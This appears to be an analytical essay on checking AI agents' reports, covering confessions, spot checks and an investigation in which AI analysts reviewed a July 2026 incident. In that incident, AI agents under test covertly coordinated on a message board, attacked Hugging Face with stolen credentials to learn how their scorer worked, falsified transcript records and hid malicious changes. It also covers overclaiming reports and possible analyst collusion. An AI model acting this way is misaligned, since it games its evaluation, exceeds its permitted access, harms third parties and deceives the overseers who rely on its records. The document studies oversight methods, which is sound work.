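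A confession is still the agent's own account, so it can't replace checking the underlying work. Suppose that 72 of the 200 leaf workers have made false coverage statements, 58 of them confess, and no honest worker confesses by mistake. The other 142 workers include 14 whose statements are false. If a perfect checker examined 25 of those 142 workers' statements at random, the chance of finding at least one false statement would be about 94%. The company could use the confessions to locate most of the problems and the random checks to judge whether workers who didn't confess can be trusted.

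Confessions also don't guarantee that ordinary reports will improve. In OverclaimBench, OpenAI's later GPT-5.6-luna still gave misleading reports on most of the reviews it left incomplete, though the benchmark didn't include a request for a confession.

### Accuracy only where checks are likely

Training on checked cases may teach an agent to be accurate only when it expects a check. If a trainer checks claims about test results but never claims about which files the agent read, the agent loses reward only for false claims about the results, and training does not directly correct false claims about the files. The same could happen if checks occur only in short tasks, or only in a test environment that the agent can recognise.

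The Gujarat experiment provides good evidence that people report more accurately when they expect a check. Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit at plants under the new rules. They had the skill to measure accurately at both groups of plants. A company that estimated their accuracy from the back-checked plants alone would have badly overestimated it at the others.

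Another result from Gujarat is more encouraging. When the engineers began visiting plants that were under the old rules, audit firms that had recently had a reading checked at one of these plants began to report more accurately at the others. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative and think the firms had realised that the other plants could be checked too. The result suggests that reports on unchecked work can become more accurate when reporters can't rule out a check, but not that the improvement would last if they could rule one out.

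Advani found a low rate of false success among AI agents where the simulated customer could verify the outcome, but this is only weak evidence for the objection. A model may also learn a general habit of accurate reporting from training and apply it even where no check is possible, which would also explain high accuracy on checked work.

A trainer can reduce the risk by giving every type of claim some chance of being checked and by making checked tasks look the same as unchecked ones. To test whether the accuracy carries over to unchecked types, the trainer can leave one type of claim, such as coverage statements, out of the training checks and deep-check it afterwards. If false claims fell from 20% to 2% among the checked types but stayed at 20% in the type left out, the model would have learned to be accurate only on the types that were checked, and the company would need to keep checking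 everything else.

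## Spot-checking AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated scorer for their tasks worked. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what the agents had done and why. They had other AI agents do most of the reading, and had to decide how far to trust the results.

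### Three layers of analysis

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. Their analysts were agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, often with their own layers of subagents.

Much of the analysis had three layers. At the bottom, GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript in pieces, looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. It listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the others, sometimes sent subagents to read whole transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators drew on these write-ups for the published report. They ran twelve such sweeps over the full set of transcripts.

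The investigators also read many messages and parts of many transcripts themselves. Analysis agents had usually picked those parts, although the investigators read some random ones too. Reading a part that an agent picked can correct the finding based on it, but it can't reveal events the agent overlooked or show how often other findings are wrong.

The investigators could have estimated the error rate by checking a random sample of claims from the write-ups. At half an hour per claim, the three of them could have checked 60 claims in ten hours each. If all 60 were correct, they could have estimated that the error rate was below about 5%. Half an hour may be too little, because many messages and fragments of reasoning made little sense without a lot of context. For some time, the investigators thought that "PHASEONE", an agent's name that appeared all over the board, was a stage in a project.

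### Tracing 100 messages to their authors

The most useful check was an upward check for omissions, which tested whether the investigators had the right transcripts. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion, and nobody knew how many participating agents that search had missed. On their second visit, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and had an analysis agent look for the transcript each one came from.

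Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the analysis agent traced only three to their author. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six, so the agent had missed at least half of those it could have traced. With so few messages, the first result is compatible with a true share anywhere from 4% to 48%, and the second with 16% to 68%. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack, traced 25% of them, and put the true share at roughly 30%, which meant the investigators had been studying less than a third of the relevant activity.

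OpenAI responded by providing about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators drew another 100 messages and told the analysis agent to try again by other means whenever a search failed. It found the exact action that wrote 93 of them and the probable author of six more, mostly agents whose transcripts had gaps or ended too early. One message had no identifiable author. (The detailed breakdown lists seven messages in the middle group, which makes 101 in total. One message may fall into two categories.)

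One failure in 100 gives a 95% upper bound of 4.7% on the share of messages whose author is missing from the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset wrote "well over 95%" of the messages. That is a fair reading of the best estimate, 99%, but slightly stronger than the sample alone supports at 95% confidence. Seven messages had no matching action, so the transcripts record an estimated 93% of the activity, with a lower bound of about 87%. This is consistent with the investigators' own figure of a bit over 90%.

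These bounds assume that the analyst's matches are correct. An agent told to keep trying may settle for a wrong match, and the investigators don't report how many of the 93 matches a person confirmed. If one match in 20 were wrong, the estimated share of messages with a known author would fall from 99% to 94%.

The sample was also drawn from messages rather than agents, so an important agent that wrote little could be missing from the dataset even though nearly every message has a known author. The board held about 63,000 messages other than files, or roughly 50 per agent. If 60 agents who wrote only five messages each were missing from the dataset, their 300 messages would make up less than 0.5% of the board, and a random sample of 100 would include none of them 62% of the time.

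The draw also left out anything that wasn't on this board when OpenAI copied it. The agents had other channels, though the sweeps suggested that these carried only a small part of the relevant communication. Even a complete set of transcripts would not show whether the analysts had read them correctly.

### Checking the reconstructed times

The investigators needed the time of each action to work out the order of events, but the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. An analysis agent wrote software to find moments in the transcripts when an agent had seen the real time, for example after checking the date on the computer. The software estimated the times in between by assuming the steps were evenly spaced.

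To test this method, the investigators hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 such tests, the typical error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. But known times tend to occur close together, so the test mostly covered the stretches where estimating was easy.

In a much smaller test against independent evidence, OpenAI looked up the exact times of 20 actions, ten that the software had read directly and ten that it had estimated. The times it had read were right to within seconds, and the estimates to within a few minutes. Because only ten estimates were checked, up to 26% of such estimates could still be badly wrong at the 95% confidence level. Wijk and colleagues trust most of the times but warn that some in sparse stretches, or near the start or end of a transcript, may be off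 by hours.

Implausible results were another warning sign. One case of record tampering appeared to have happened before the message board existed. The investigators think the time was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or the event wasn't tampering.

### What the analysts got wrong

The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, often hard to understand and with the most important findings not clearly marked. At 500 words a page, just reading a thousand pages takes one person more than 30 hours. For three of the twelve sweeps, the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis.

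The investigators took a while to notice some errors. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and another described differences between two sets of transcripts when there were none. Comparing totals can expose such errors. When analysts built a second message database from the transcripts, it held about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, although the board itself had yielded just over 70,000 messages and files. The investigators think most of the excess came from messages that agents had tried and failed to post.

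The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave it a harmless-sounding description. One analyst's account of this didn't make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, and it replied that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the agent had "approval from the board", meaning the other agents. Semafor compares this to excusing a bank robber because his accomplices approved the robbery.

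A second opinion from a similar analyst therefore made the error worse. A better check might be to give the second analyst only the agent's actions, without its reasoning or the first analyst's account, and ask what those actions did to Hugging Face. Arslan's and Ghafouri's experiments suggest this could help, but the investigators don't report trying it.

Caveats also disappeared between layers, including in the investigators' own writing. Their main text lists 351 messages that agents had rigged to report on the scorer, but the appendix says that most of these are probably false positives. An analyst sorted 100 agents by their reasons for joining the attack, and the investigators warn in the full report that nobody had time to inspect the labels in detail. Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, published a short summary the next day that gives the most common reason without that warning.

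Some claims were hard to recheck because the investigators wrote much of the report away from OpenAI, without access to the transcripts. They lost track of which agent had written one of the lines they quote. In another case, they couldn't confirm that an agent had run an experiment it seemed to have decided on. If the AI analysts had recorded a transcript number and position for every claim, the investigators could at least have looked up both passages on their next visit. Outside readers can check even less, because OpenAI limited the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version.

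### Sweeps with unknown error rates

The investigators give examples of misses and false positives, but for none of the twelve sweeps do they report what share of real cases it caught or how often it flagged something wrongly. A sweep that finds little is therefore hard to interpret. The search for agents trying to warn a human found only three to six examples, all of agents that briefly considered it and did nothing. For this to be good evidence that warnings were rare, the sweep would have to be able to recognise most of them.

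There is reason to doubt this, because an early sweep for deception missed the falsified records in the transcripts. The investigators found them on their third visit, while following up on that sweep's results, and then ran a sweep specifically for tampering. Further analysis found 96 affected transcripts but still missed several known cases, including one by the agent that started the message board. If that analysis caught 80% of the affected transcripts, for example, the true number would be 120.

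The results also depended on how the classifier interpreted its instructions. It found clear interest in tampering with transcripts among at least 20% of agents. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of interfering with the scorer. Planting a few dozen known examples in copies of the transcripts would have helped measure how many cases the classifier missed, but the schedule left no time for this without dropping other work.

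### Transcripts with false entries

The 96 transcripts are the roughly 7% in which agents had falsified some tool calls. The investigators saw only small, obvious tests. They argue that if agents had progressed to tampering that left no trace, some cases of intermediate severity should have turned up, and none did. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on searches by the same analysts that initially missed the obvious cases.

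Although 7% of transcripts contained a false entry, the share of entries that were false could be much smaller. If each affected transcript had five false results among 5,000, only about one result in 13,500 would be false overall. For most questions, the transcripts would still be good evidence. But random checks would almost never find the false entries, and agents that falsify records on purpose will do so where it matters to them. These agents wanted to convince a scorer that they had solved their tasks legitimately, so their transcripts are weakest as evidence that they did. On this point, a transcript deserves little more trust than the agent's own account, which is the lowest grade of evidence.

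An investigator can reduce the problem by comparing each transcript with a record from another system. The traced messages allow this to some extent, since the transcript shows an agent sending a message and the board shows that it arrived. The board may be unreliable too, because OpenAI copied it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages and saw none succeed, but they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy.

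### Whether the analysts could have lied

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators worried that reading about so much cooperation between agents might make their AI analysts more inclined to collude with those agents. The investigators noticed no lies from the analysts but acknowledge that they might have missed some.

That caution is justified, because the investigators mostly read what the analysts showed them, and a dishonest analyst could most easily have misled them by leaving an event out of a long write-up. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, adds in a post on X that the analysts were about as capable as the agents they were studying, so the investigators couldn't count on them to detect a clever deception. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), he had no strong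 reason to think the analysts would sabotage this investigation, but he expects that to change.

Rerunning some sweeps with another company's model would have made it harder for one model to hide something. It would also have required sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor, or finding a capable model that could run on OpenAI's own computers.

### The case for using AI analysts anyway

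Wijk and colleagues defend their method by saying that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. A rough estimate of the reading time supports this. If the average transcript contained 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 130,000 hours to read all 1,300 transcripts, or about 65 years of full-time work. The investigators had six days on site and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI.

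The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors and written more useful reports. As a result, they are less confident in their account of this incident than in their understanding of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.
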